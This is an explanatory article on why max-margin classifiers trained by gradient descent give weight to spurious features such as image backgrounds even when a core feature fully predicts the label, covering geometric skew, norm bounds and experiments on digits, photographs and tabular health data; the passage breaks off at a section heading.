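# Why max-margin classifiers use spurious features even when a core feature fully predicts the label

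## Margins, core features and spurious features

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, and training fits the rule to labeled examples. Some features of these examples correlate with the label only because of how people collected the data. Such a correlation is spurious, and a classifier that relies on it makes mistakes once the correlation weakens or reverses. Classifiers often rely on spurious features because the inputs contain nothing more reliable. It is less obvious why training still gives weight to a spurious feature when another feature determines the label without error. This happens even in linear classifiers, which are simple enough for the causes to be described exactly.

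*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) poses the usual illustration as a thought experiment. A neural network is trained on photographs of cows, mostly in green pasture, and camels, mostly in desert. It learns to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) offers a small amount of real evidence from Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, which was given three photographs of cows. For the one on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", at 0.99 confidence. For one beach picture, the top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another, the most specific animal label was "mammal". The paper's error rates come from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, not from a cow-and-camel classifier. A network misclassified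 19% of animal images from camera sites in its training set and 41% of those from new sites.

In the cow example, the animal's shape is the core feature because its relation to the label holds in every setting of interest. Shape also fully predicts the label, since a cow has the same shape against any background. The background is the spurious feature because it correlates with the label in training, but that correlation may vanish or reverse later. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses both terms. Other authors call core features "invariant" or "stable" and spurious features "shortcut" features.

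*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) builds a theory of spurious features around the few training examples whose spurious feature disagrees with the label. In Nagarajan's slides for a talk on the work, the training set has 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. The 90 animals whose background agrees with the label are majority points, and the other 10 are minority points. The share of majority points, here 0.9, is the correlation level, p.

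### The max-margin classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input x by a weight and adds up the results, sometimes along with a constant b, the intercept. The total, w·x + b, is the score. Each label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score. The margin of a point is its label times its score, so it is positive when the prediction is right. A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights gives every point a positive margin, and if one such choice exists, infinitely many do.

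To choose among the separating classifiers by margin, we first have to fix the scale of the weight vector w. If we leave out the intercept for now, doubling w doubles every margin without changing any prediction. One way to fix the scale is to set the norm ‖w‖ = 1 and find the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. That smallest margin is then the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. The other way is to require a margin of at least 1 on every training point and find the shortest w that meets this requirement.

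The two problems have the same solution up to scale, and Cesa-Bianchi (2024), in *Support Vector Machines*, gives a short proof. Take a vector u of length 1 whose smallest margin is γ. Then w = u/γ has a smallest margin of exactly 1, and its length is 1/γ. Going the other way, take any w whose margins are all at least 1 and divide it by its own length. The result has length 1 and a smallest margin of at least 1/‖w‖. A larger γ thus goes with a shorter w, and the largest γ with the shortest w. In symbols, if w\* is the shortest vector that satisfies

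yᵢ (w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i,

then the largest margin that any vector of length 1 can achieve is 1/‖w\*‖, and the vector that achieves it is w\*/‖w\*‖.

This w\* is the max-margin classifier, also known as the minimum-norm separator or the hard-margin support vector machine. The minimum-norm form is the more useful of the two for questions about spurious features. It defines w\* as the weights with the smallest squared norm that give every training point a margin of at least 1. A weight v on a feature with values +B and −B shifts margins by vB and adds v² to the squared norm, so the same shift adds less to the squared norm when B is larger.

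The solution depends only on the support vectors, the points whose margin is exactly 1. Cesa-Bianchi notes that deleting all the other points would leave w\* unchanged. Copying a training point a thousand times also has no effect, because each copy only repeats an existing constraint. A large group of examples can therefore affect the solution more than a small one only if it contains more distinct points.

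### Where gradient descent ends up

Practitioners seldom solve the minimum-norm problem directly. They usually choose a loss function and reduce it by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a point with margin m the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) and the exponential loss is e^(−m). Neither formula contains the norm of the weights. Even so, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on any linearly separable dataset, from any starting point and with a small enough step size, the direction of the weights converges to that of the max-margin classifier:

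w(t)/‖w(t)‖ → w\*/‖w\*‖ as the number of steps t grows.

A rough argument starts from the fact that both losses stay above zero at every finite margin. On separable data, longer weights can therefore always reduce the loss, so the norm grows without limit and only the direction of the weights can converge. Each training point contributes to the gradient in proportion to about e^(−m), where m is its margin. If two points have margins of 1 and 2, the first contributes about 2.7 times as much as the second. Once the weights are ten times as long, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. In the end only the points with the smallest margin still move the weights, and the direction becomes a combination of those points with non-negative coefficients, which is the optimality condition for the minimum-norm problem. Convergence is slow, but the limit does not depend on the starting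 weights.

The theorem covers classifiers without an intercept. Adding an intercept b in the usual way, as the weight on an extra input fixed at 1, puts b² into the norm, so the limit differs slightly from the textbook support vector machine. The theorem is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues warned that the popular optimiser Adam changes the outcome, but according to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Adam still reaches the ordinary max-margin direction when its stability constant, a small number that guards against division by zero, stays fixed and positive. Without the constant, Adam maximises a margin that uses a different norm.

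With explicit regularisation, where the training loss includes a penalty on the squared norm, the fitted direction also approaches w\* as the penalty shrinks towards zero. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses both routes to analyse linear probes, which are linear classifiers that researchers fit to the internal representations of a trained neural network. The max-margin classifier therefore describes something people use with modern models. The result for whole networks is weaker. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Lyu and Li showed that, for a class called homogeneous networks, any direction that gradient descent converges to satisfies the first-order conditions of a max-margin problem, but those conditions do not guarantee the largest margin.

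### Four points and a puzzle

In the simplest version of the cow and camel problem, the max-margin classifier puts no weight on the background, even though the background predicts the label correctly 90% of the time.

Nagarajan and colleagues reduce each animal to two numbers. The core value equals the label y. The spurious value is yB for a share p of the training points and −yB for the rest, where B, the spurious scale, is any positive number. Every training point then falls on one of four spots. Write w_c for the weight on the core value and w_s for the weight on the spurious value, and put the intercept back in:

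| Training points | Label | Core value | Spurious value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass (majority) | +1 | +1 | +B | w_c + B·w_s + b |
| Camels on sand (majority) | −1 | −1 | −B | w_c + B·w_s − b |
| Cows on sand (minority) | +1 | +1 | −B | w_c − B·w_s + b |
| Camels on grass (minority) | −1 | −1 | +B | w_c − B·w_s − b |

All four margins must be at least 1. Their sum is 4w_c, because the w_s and b terms cancel, so w_c must be at least 1. The squared norm w_c² + w_s² is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only when w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. With b = 0, these weights give every point a margin of exactly 1, so they are the max-margin solution, which puts no weight on the spurious feature.

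A large spurious scale B lets a small weight on the background change the margins a lot, but using the background still doesn't reduce the norm. The average of the two minority rows gives w_c ≥ 1 + B·w_s, so any positive background weight forces the core weight up. With B = 10 and w_s = 0.1, the background adds 1 to the margins of the majority points, which already meet the margin constraint, and subtracts 1 from those of the minority points. To restore the minority margins, w_c has to rise from 1 to 2, which increases the squared norm from 1 to 4.01.

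The solution is the same whether the correlation level p is 0.9 or 0.999999, as long as the training set contains at least one minority point. At p = 1 the two minority rows disappear, and the max-margin solution becomes w_c = 1/(1 + B²) and w_s = B/(1 + B²). With B = 10, the background then contributes about 99% of every margin, and adding a single cow on sand to the training set reduces that share to zero.

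Real classifiers do not behave this way. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the core feature is fully predictive in two standard image benchmarks. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair. The core feature is the hair colour in the picture, and the spurious feature is gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The core feature is the bird's body, and the spurious feature is a background of water or land. Both training sets contain exceptions to the spurious correlation, which should be enough by the calculation above. Yet when Sagawa and colleagues trained models large enough to fit every training example, test errors were highest on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land.

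Nagarajan and colleagues produced the effect without a neural network, in a linear example built from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. A random transformation expands each image into enough dimensions to make the classes linearly separable. One extra coordinate, with value +B or −B, stands in for the background. They fitted a max-margin classifier and tested it on data in which the extra coordinate always had the value associated with the wrong class. Test accuracy was lower when the coordinate and the label were more strongly correlated in training.

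### Tasks that ought to be easy

Nagarajan and colleagues set aside two earlier explanations for why classifiers use spurious features. The older one is that the core features are noisy. In the synthetic data of Sagawa and colleagues, for instance, each core coordinate has a mean equal to the label but a variance of 100, while the spurious coordinates have a variance of 1. The core features then only partly predict the label, so the most accurate predictor for the training distribution also uses the spurious ones. This explanation is correct for noisy core features, but as the noise shrinks to zero, the most accurate predictor uses only the core feature. Noise therefore cannot explain failures where a core feature such as shape fully determines the label.

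The other account is that networks trained by gradient descent favour features with a simple relation to the label, and the spurious feature may be the simpler one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests this with inputs in which one coordinate predicts the label linearly with 95% accuracy, and several others predict it perfectly but only through a more complicated pattern of seven slabs. Fully connected networks relied on the linear coordinate alone. Scrambling the perfect coordinates did not change their predictions, and they had a 5% error rate that they could have avoided. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not fix this. However, this explanation requires a core feature that is hard to learn, and in the digit task a flat boundary through the core features separates the classes.

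To keep such causes out, Nagarajan and colleagues restrict themselves to tasks that meet five constraints. They imagine a family of settings, each with its own distribution of data, and consider the classifier whose worst error across the whole family is as small as possible. The core features are, by definition, the ones this robust classifier uses. The constraints are these:

1. The core features are fully predictive, so the robust classifier makes no errors in any setting. This excludes failures in which the spurious feature supplies information that noisy core features lack.
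2. The core features have the same distribution in every setting. Otherwise a classifier could fail merely because the test cases are harder: if the true boundary is at −0.5 but training contains only core values of ±2 and ±3, the max-margin boundary lands at 0 and misclassifies a positive example at −0.4.
3. Given the label, the core and spurious features are independent. This excludes failures that come from a neat geometric relation between the two in training, such as core and spurious values that always add up to the label.
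4. The spurious feature is a single number with two values in training, +B and −B. This excludes the case of many weak spurious features, each right a little more than half the time, whose sum separates the entire training set and leaves no minority points.
5. The core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates. This excludes tangled inputs: if the second coordinate holds the core value y plus a spurious ±0.5, its sign always matches the label, and the max-margin classifier gives it a weight of 0.4 beside 0.8 on the pure core coordinate.

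Some of these constraints are unrealistic. Nagarajan and colleagues admit this about the second, since the mix of cow breeds could well differ from one place to another. But the constraints strengthen the argument, because each one rules out a reason a classifier might fail. If a classifier still fails under all five, there must be a different explanation.

The four-point dataset and the digit task both satisfy the five constraints, but the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature only in the digit task. The constraints don't specify how the core features are arranged within each class. In the four-point dataset, all cows have the same core value, so fitting the few exceptions takes as large a core weight as fitting all the animals. Handwritten digits, in contrast, vary from one image to the next.

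## Geometric skew: why few exceptions make a spurious feature cheap to use

Some handwritten digits look more like the opposite class than others do. The closer the hardest training image lies to the boundary, the longer the weight vector has to be to give it a margin of 1. A large sample usually contains harder images than a small one, and Nagarajan and colleagues base their explanation on this difference.

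Suppose a training set has 950 animals on their usual background and 50 exceptions. A classifier can fit it using only the core features. Let N_all be the smallest norm of core weights that gives all 1,000 animals a margin of at least 1. A classifier can also put some weight on the background, which gives the 950 majority animals a positive margin all at once, and use the core features mainly to classify the 50 exceptions correctly. The core weights then have to fit the exceptions and also outweigh the background, which pushes the exceptions' scores in the wrong direction. Let N_min be the smallest norm of core weights that gives the exceptions alone a margin of at least 1. If N_min is much smaller than N_all and the background weight adds little to the norm, the combined classifier has a smaller total norm than the core-only one.

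Both classifiers fit the training set without error, so the max-margin criterion favors the one with the smaller norm. The geometric skew is the gap between N_min and N_all. This gap is zero in the four-point dataset.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A small change to the four-point dataset creates a skew. The numbers are ours, although Nagarajan and colleagues draw a similar picture. The majority points are at y(1, B) and the minority points are at y(m, −B), where the first coordinate is the core value, the second is the spurious value, and m is at least 1. A cow on grass is at (1, B) and a cow on sand is at (m, −B), with the camels at the mirror-image positions. The minority points are m times as far from the core-only boundary as the majority points.

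These four points can represent a much larger dataset in which they are the points nearest to the boundary in each group. Animals with larger core values would have larger margins, so they would not be support vectors.

Write s = B·w_s for the spurious contribution, which is the amount the spurious feature adds to the margins of majority points and subtracts from those of minority points. By symmetry we can set the intercept to zero, which leaves two conditions:

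w_c + s ≥ 1 for the majority,

m·w_c − s ≥ 1 for the minority.

The squared norm to minimise is w_c² + s²/B².

At s = 0, the majority needs a core weight of 1, while the minority needs only 1/m. Increasing s lowers the core weight that the majority needs, which is 1 − s, and raises the one that the minority needs, which is (1 + s)/m. The two are equal when

w_c = 2/(m + 1) and s = (m − 1)/(m + 1).

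Beyond the crossing point, increasing s makes both terms of the squared norm larger, so the solution cannot lie there. Before the crossing point, the squared norm is (1 − s)² + s²/B², which falls as s increases until s reaches B²/(1 + B²). The crossing point is therefore the max-margin solution whenever (m − 1)/(m + 1) is no larger than B²/(1 + B²), which simplifies to B² ≥ (m − 1)/2.

With m = 5 and B = 2, the core weight and the spurious weight are both 1/3. A majority point gets 1/3 from the core feature and 2/3 from the spurious one, while a minority point gets 5/3 from the core feature and −2/3 from the spurious one, so every margin is 1. This classifier has a norm of 0.47, less than half the norm of 1 that the core-only classifier needs.

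A test point at core distance 1 with its spurious value flipped, such as a typical cow on sand, has margin w_c − s = (3 − m)/(m + 1), which is negative when m exceeds 3. For m = 5 the margin is −1/3, so the classifier classifies the cow as a camel. The training set contained cows on sand, but they were all easy to recognise by shape. A flipped point further from the boundary can still be classified correctly. At core distance c its margin is (2c − m + 1)/(m + 1), so for m = 5 the classifier misclassifies only flipped points at a core distance below 2. How much accuracy falls therefore depends on how many test points lie close to the boundary.

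If B² is smaller than (m − 1)/2, the minority points have margins above 1 and do not affect the solution. The classifier is the same as if the training set contained no exceptions, with s = B²/(1 + B²). For m = 5 and B = 1, both weights are 1/2 and the minority margin is 2. Even a thousand exceptions with margins above 1 would leave the classifier unchanged, whereas in the four-point dataset one exception of each kind was enough to remove the spurious weight.

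### The general theorem

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the same effect occurs in any task that meets their five constraints. Their informal Theorem 1 covers the case B = 1 and bounds the spurious weight on both sides:

1 − 2√(N_min/N_all) ≤ w_s ≤ N_all/N_min − 1.

The lower bound approaches 1 as the weight norm needed to fit the exceptions becomes very small, and the upper bound is 0 when fitting them takes as large a norm as fitting the whole dataset.

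The full version, Theorem 3, allows any positive B and bounds the spurious contribution s = B·w_s. It uses two more norms. N_maj is the smallest norm of core weights that give the majority points alone a margin of at least 1. The repair norm, R, is the smallest norm of core weights that give every minority point a margin of at least 1 and no majority point a negative margin. The condition on the majority makes R at least N_min, though the two are about equal in image data. R is at most N_all, because weights that give all points a margin of 1 also meet the conditions for R.

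As printed, the lower bound in Theorem 3 is 1 − 2√(R/N_all + c²), where c = 1/(2B·N_all), or zero if that expression is negative. The proof in fact yields the square of the ratio under the root:

s ≥ 1 − 2√((R/N_all)² + c²).

The ratio is at most 1, so squaring it can only make it smaller. The printed bound is therefore true but weaker than necessary. When B is large and c is negligible, the proof's version is 1 − 2R/N_all, which is positive if the repair norm is less than half of N_all. The printed version is positive only if the repair norm is less than a quarter of N_all.

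The informal theorem leaves out c, so it should not be taken literally when B·N_all is small. With B = 1, N_all = 1 and exceptions that need almost no weight norm to fit, it gives a spurious weight of at least about 1, but the example above shows the true value is 1/2.

**Lower bound.** The proof starts by building one particular classifier. Take the core weights that achieve the repair norm R, double them, and add a spurious weight of 1/B. On a minority point, the doubled core weights contribute at least 2 and the spurious feature subtracts 1. On a majority point, the doubled core weights contribute at least 0 and the spurious feature adds 1. Every training point thus has a margin of at least 1. The squared norm of this classifier is 4R² + 1/B², and since the max-margin classifier w\* has the smallest norm of all,

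‖w\*‖ ≤ √(4R² + 1/B²).

The next step shows that a classifier with a small spurious contribution cannot be this short. If |s| is 1 or more, the bound on its size already holds, so suppose it is less than 1. The spurious feature can then add at most |s| to any margin, and the core weights, together with the intercept, must supply at least 1 − |s| on every training point. Dividing them by 1 − |s| would give every point a margin of at least 1 without the spurious feature, which by definition takes a norm of at least N_all. The core weights therefore have a norm of at least (1 − |s|)·N_all. Putting the two inequalities together gives

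(1 − |s|)·N_all ≤ √(4R² + 1/B²),

and solving for |s| gives the lower bound.

The argument so far shows only that the spurious weight is large in magnitude, so it could still be negative. A negative weight would reduce the margins of majority points, so the core weights would have to give those points margins above 1, which takes a norm greater than N_maj. This is impossible if √(4R² + 1/B²) is at most N_maj. The condition means that using the spurious feature and repairing the exceptions takes no more norm than fitting the majority with core features.

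**Upper bound.** Whatever its sign, the spurious weight reduces the margins of one group by |s|, and the core weights must give that group at least 1 + |s| to make up for it. If the minority is the cheaper group to fit, so that N_min ≤ N_maj, this takes a norm of at least (1 + |s|)·N_min. The core-only classifier is also a valid solution, so the max-margin classifier cannot have a norm above N_all. Hence (1 + |s|)·N_min ≤ N_all, or

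|s| ≤ N_all/N_min − 1.

The spurious weight cannot be larger than the norm of the whole classifier, which gives a second upper bound, |s| ≤ B·N_all. The theorem uses the smaller of the two bounds.

In the two-dimensional example with m = 5 and B = 2, N_all and N_maj are both 1, and R and N_min are both 1/5. The lower bound is 1 − √(0.16 + 0.25), or 0.36, although its printed form would give zero. The two upper bounds are 4 and 2, and the actual spurious contribution is 0.67. The table shows the same calculation for other values of m, with B = 2.

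| m | Lower bound on s | Actual s | Upper bound on s | Margin of a flipped point at core distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 2 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 2 | −0.60 |

The bounds are loose, and Nagarajan and colleagues write that they did not try to make them tight. Most of the slack in the lower bound comes from the classifier constructed in the proof. For m = 5, this classifier has a core weight of 0.4, a spurious weight of 0.5 and a norm of 0.64, while the best classifier has a norm of 0.47. The constructed classifier gives the majority points a margin of 1.4, more than they need, because the proof leaves out the core features' contribution to that margin.

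In the row for m = 2, N_min is half of N_all and the theorem's lower bound is zero, yet the classifier still gets a third of its majority margin from the spurious feature. A lower bound of zero is therefore no evidence that a classifier ignores the spurious feature. The upper bound can be evidence of this, but only if N_min is close to N_all. In the row for m = 1 they are equal, and the theorem reproduces the result for the four-point dataset. The same holds for any dataset in which every set of core values occurs with both spurious values. This is why Nagarajan and colleagues call the skew necessary as well as sufficient for a max-margin classifier to fail on these tasks.

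The theorem also explains why accuracy falls gradually in the digit task. As the correlation level p rises towards 1, the minority shrinks, fitting it with the core features takes a smaller weight norm, and the lower bound on s rises. Flipping the spurious value of a majority point lowers its margin by 2s, so when s is close to 1, a support vector goes from a margin of 1 to about −1. As p falls towards 0.5, the norm needed to fit the minority becomes comparable to the norm needed for the whole dataset, and the upper bound shrinks, though not necessarily to zero. For example, if fitting half of the data takes 80% of the norm needed for all of it, the upper bound is 0.25.

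The proof does not use several of the five constraints. It assumes that the core features can separate the training set and that the spurious feature takes the values +B and −B in its own coordinate. It does not assume that the core and spurious features are independent, so it covers the two-dimensional example, where they are dependent. It also holds whether or not the classifier has more weights than training points.

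### How large the spurious feature has to be

The spurious scale B enters the lower bound only through the product B·N_all. The number 1/N_all is the largest margin, in units of distance, that a classifier can achieve with core features alone. If we call this distance γ, the lower bound becomes

s ≥ 1 − √(4(R/N_all)² + (γ/B)²).

The bound can be positive only if B is larger than γ, the distance between the boundary and the nearest images. In a hard task that distance can be small, so the spurious feature can meet this condition even if it is small compared with the whole input. In the digit task, Nagarajan and colleagues set B to 100, about a tenth of the length of the core feature vector.

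When B is smaller, the exceptions must also be easier to fit for the bound to be positive. If B is twice γ, R must be below 43% of N_all. If B is only 10% larger than γ, the limit is 21%. Nagarajan and colleagues use this to explain why one of their tasks, with tinted pictures of cats and dogs, needed a much smaller minority than usual to produce a similar loss of accuracy, since its spurious feature was weak. A classifier can still rely on a spurious feature when R is above these limits, because they are sufficient but not necessary. In the two-dimensional example with m = 5, lowering B to 1 makes it equal to γ. The bound then no longer guarantees that the classifier uses the spurious feature, but that feature still supplies half of the majority margin.

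A large B helps because a contribution of s adds only s²/B² to the squared norm. Holstege and colleagues derive a general version of this. They rewrite the minimum-norm problem in coordinates where the data have the same variance in every direction. The squared norm then becomes the sum of v_k²/λ_k, where v_k is the weight on direction k and λ_k is the variance of the original data along it. A weight of the same size therefore adds less when the original variance was large. They call this a simplicity bias, because they define simple features as those that lie along high-variance directions. By that definition, a spurious feature can be simple just because of its units. Multiplying every background value by ten doesn't change the information in the data, but the same contribution from the background then adds only a hundredth as much to the squared norm.

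However, a large scale is not enough without the skew, as the four-point dataset showed. In the two-dimensional example, once B² exceeds (m − 1)/2, the contribution s stays at (m − 1)/(m + 1) however large B becomes. Increasing B further only lets a smaller weight make the same contribution, and the weight norm needed to classify the exceptions correctly limits s.

### When the training set contains no exceptions

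If the spurious feature agrees with the label on every training point, there is nothing to repair, and we can calculate its contribution exactly. The core weights must supply 1 − s on every point, which takes a norm of (1 − s)·N_all. The total squared norm is then (1 − s)²·N_all² + s²/B², and its minimum is at

s = B²/(B² + γ²).

A spurious feature with B equal to γ supplies half of the smallest margin, and one with B equal to 3γ supplies nine tenths. The core weight never falls to zero, but if B is larger than γ, the classifier gets the nearest points wrong when their spurious value flips. This happens even though the core feature separates the data perfectly by itself, because reaching the same margin with both features takes a smaller weight norm than using the core feature alone.

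*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) extends the calculation to several spurious features. Suppose the core feature has size a, the spurious features have sizes b₁ to b_k, and all of them agree with the label on every training point. Multiplying each input by its label then turns the training set into copies of one vector, (a, b₁, …, b_k). The shortest w that gives this vector a margin of 1 is parallel to it, so each weight is proportional to the size of its feature, and each feature's contribution to the margin is proportional to the square of its size. If all the spurious features flip, the margin has the sign of a² − (b₁² + … + b_k²). The classifier can therefore get such a point wrong even when the core feature is larger than every spurious feature. With four spurious features, each half the size of the core feature, the margin is already zero.

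Real datasets rarely contain a spurious feature without exceptions, but the many weak features that the fourth constraint excludes can combine into one. Nagarajan and colleagues analyse this case with one core feature and D spurious features, each with value +1 or −1. Each spurious feature agrees with the label, independently of the others, with a probability of at least 1/2 + c/2, where c here is the strength of the correlation. If all D spurious features get the same weight, 1/√D, the weight vector has length 1 and the average margin is at least c√D, which grows with D. The random variation around the average stays about the same size, so with enough features, every training point ends up on the correct side of the boundary.

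Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent terms can stray from its average, tells us how many features are enough. With n training points, the smallest margin is at least c√D/2 with probability 1 − δ if

D ≥ (8/c²)·ln(n/δ).

The paper gives a much smaller threshold, which does not follow from the inequality its proof uses. This does not affect the rest of the argument. The summed spurious features act as a single feature without exceptions, and the max-margin classifier divides its weight between them and the core feature in proportion to the margin each can achieve. The core feature achieves a margin of 1 per unit of weight, so the norm of the spurious weights is at least c√D/2 times the core weight.

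For example, suppose each spurious feature agrees with the label only 60% of the time, so c = 0.2. With 1,000 training points and δ = 0.01, about 2,300 features are enough. The norm of the spurious weights is then at least 4.8 times the core weight, and they contribute at least 23 times as much to the smallest margin. No single spurious feature would look suspicious, and each has hundreds of exceptions in the training set. The classifier still relies on these features because the exceptions fall on different training points for different features.

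The fifth constraint excludes tangled inputs, in which a coordinate mixes core and spurious values. These inputs lead to the same situation, because that coordinate has no exceptions either.

### Where the difference in norms comes from

The theorem relates the spurious weight to the norms, but it does not prove that fitting a small minority takes a much smaller norm than fitting a whole dataset. N_min is never larger than N_all, because each additional training point adds a constraint, which cannot lower the smallest possible norm. But the lower bound is positive only if the repair norm is less than about half of N_all, and no general law guarantees such a gap. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that norms grow with sample size in image data and took this as given. They suspect the cause is that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but they leave the explanation to future work.

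Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, point out that the theorem does not specify which distributions make the lower bound positive. Their answer depends on the distribution's tails, meaning how far its most extreme points lie from the centre. They study four groups, one for each combination of label and background, with the same round shape but different centres. If the shape is Gaussian, the furthest of n points in any given direction lies roughly √(2 ln n) from the centre. This distance keeps growing with n, so the majority groups reach further towards the boundary than the minority groups. If the shape is uniform with a sharp edge, large and small groups both reach the edge, and the difference in reach disappears as they grow.

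If the majority groups reach further than the minority groups by at least twice the spurious scale, plus a small allowance for chance, the max-margin classifier provably converges to the classifier that would result without the minority groups. If the difference becomes negligible compared with the spurious scale, it converges to the one that uses only the core feature. Likewise, in the two-dimensional example, exceptions have no influence if they lie far enough from the boundary relative to B.

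For Gaussian groups, this theorem guarantees only a modest effect. Suppose each minority group's size is the square root of each majority group's, say 100 points against 10,000. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' worked case, their condition then holds only if the spurious scale is less than about 12% of the core scale, and the spurious weight is also less than 12% of the core weight. The classifier may still put weight on larger spurious features, but the theorem does not cover them. The setting also differs from Nagarajan and colleagues' because Gaussian tails cross the boundary. The core feature separates the training set with high probability, but it is not fully predictive, and the centres have to move apart as the sample grows to keep the classes separable.

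More data can remove a geometric skew if the core features leave a real gap between the classes, because the gap limits how large the norm can grow. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes a problem with one core feature and one spurious feature, in which the classes are separated by a true margin of 0.1. As the sample grows, the margin on the training set shrinks until it settles at 0.1. Once the minority is also large enough to contain points that close to the boundary, fitting it requires as large a norm as fitting the whole training set, and the skew disappears.

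The number of exceptions needed before fitting them requires large weights depends on the dimension of the core features. With a single core feature, one exception of each class near the edge of the gap is enough. With thousands of features, an image can be hard in many different ways, and a few exceptions cannot include them all. Small weights can therefore still fit a minority much larger than the one that would require large weights in one dimension. Puli and colleagues prove a related result in which explicit noise coordinates allow small weights to fit the exceptions, so this no longer has to be assumed.

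## Geometric skew measured in image and tabular data

A geometric skew exists only if fitting a few exceptions with core features takes a much smaller weight norm than fitting the whole training set. In 2020, Nagarajan and colleagues tested this condition on handwritten digits, small photographs and a table of health data. They also looked for the same kind of failure in neural networks.

### Digits with a background coordinate

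The digit task uses 50,000 core features. To compute them, the researchers multiplied the 784 pixel values of each image by a random matrix and replaced negative results with zero. Their training sets contained at most 6,400 images, so there were always many more features than images.

With a spurious scale of 100, the max-margin classifier's accuracy on the reversed test data fell as the correlation level p rose from 0.5 to 1. The same happened with two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers used only two classes, rather than grouping all ten into two as they had with the digits, because random features classify the grouped photographs poorly even without a shift.

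They then removed the spurious coordinate and fitted max-margin classifiers to training sets of different sizes. In both datasets, the norm grew with the number of images, as did the repair norm, which appears in the theorem's lower bound.

With 50,000 features, the norm would grow with sample size even if the features were pure noise, so the observed growth does not prove that larger samples contain harder digits.

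### Obesity and public transport

Nagarajan and colleagues also used a table with only 20 features. It describes the eating habits and physical condition of people in Colombia, Peru and Mexico, including their height and weight. The task is to distinguish the three lowest levels of obesity from the three highest. Without the middle level, the table has 1,892 people, 729 of them in the test set.

The spurious feature is whether a person mainly uses public transport, coded as +1 or −1. In the original training data it has almost no relation to the label. The researchers created a correlation by drawing a biased sample in which the feature agrees with the label for 581 people and disagrees for 10. They trained a max-margin classifier on each version:

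| | Original data | Biased sample |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training points where the feature agrees with the label | 47% | 98% |
| Spurious weight as a share of the weight norm | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| Test accuracy where the feature agrees | 100% | 99.5% |
| Test accuracy where it disagrees | 100% | 57.2% |

A share of 0.12 can cause this many errors because flipping the transport feature changes it by 2, which moves a person 0.24 closer to the decision boundary. If the two test groups are otherwise alike, about two in five people are close enough for this to change the prediction. As in the image data, the norm needed to fit the table without the transport feature grew with the number of people.

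The figure of 0.12 probably understates how much the classifier relies on transport. The other four ways of travelling (car, motorbike, bicycle and walking) remained among the core features, and together they contain the same information, because anyone who does not mainly use public transport uses one of them. A minimum-norm classifier would spread the spurious weight over all five. People who travel differently may also differ in age or habits, so some of the errors may come from having only ten examples of such people in training.

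### Coloured lines and a substitute for the norm

The theorem covers linear classifiers. In a neural network, the weight norm is not simply related to the margin, because scaling up one layer can offset scaling down another. The weights also start at random values, which account for much of their norm regardless of the data. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore measured how far the weights move from their starting values by the time the network fits the training set. For a linear classifier that starts at zero, this distance equals the weight norm.

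For a fully connected network on digits, the distance grew with the number of images. For a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with the optimiser Adam and a decaying learning rate, the distance levelled off as the training set grew. The researchers attributed this to the decay, and the distance kept growing when they used stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. Some of the runs with a fixed rate never got past 99% training accuracy, so the researchers reported the distance for those runs after the last of 200 passes through the data.

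This makes the distance a weak proxy. If changing the training method can hide the trend, the trend doesn't depend only on the data. A larger training set also means more gradient steps per pass, which can move the weights further even if the additional images are no harder.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers drew a vertical line through each of the three colour channels and a horizontal line through the first. Each of the four lines was either light or dark, which gives 16 patterns, and they assigned a different pattern to each of the ten classes. Half of the training photographs had the pattern of their own class, and the rest had one of the other nine patterns at random. When the correlation changed at test time, a ResNet lost at least about 10 percentage points of accuracy.

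Nagarajan and colleagues explain this drop by the same argument as in the linear case, but the argument applies only loosely here. The exceptions make up half of the training set, and the theorem's printed lower bound is positive only if fitting that half takes less than a quarter of the norm needed to fit the whole set. The proof gives a stronger bound, but even that is positive only if fitting the exceptions takes less than half of that norm. Distance from initialisation is too rough a measure to show whether either condition holds. Statistical skew may also contribute to the drop. The researchers expect both skews to affect any network trained by gradient descent, and they isolate the statistical one only in separate experiments with duplicated data.

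### Cats and dogs in the wrong colour

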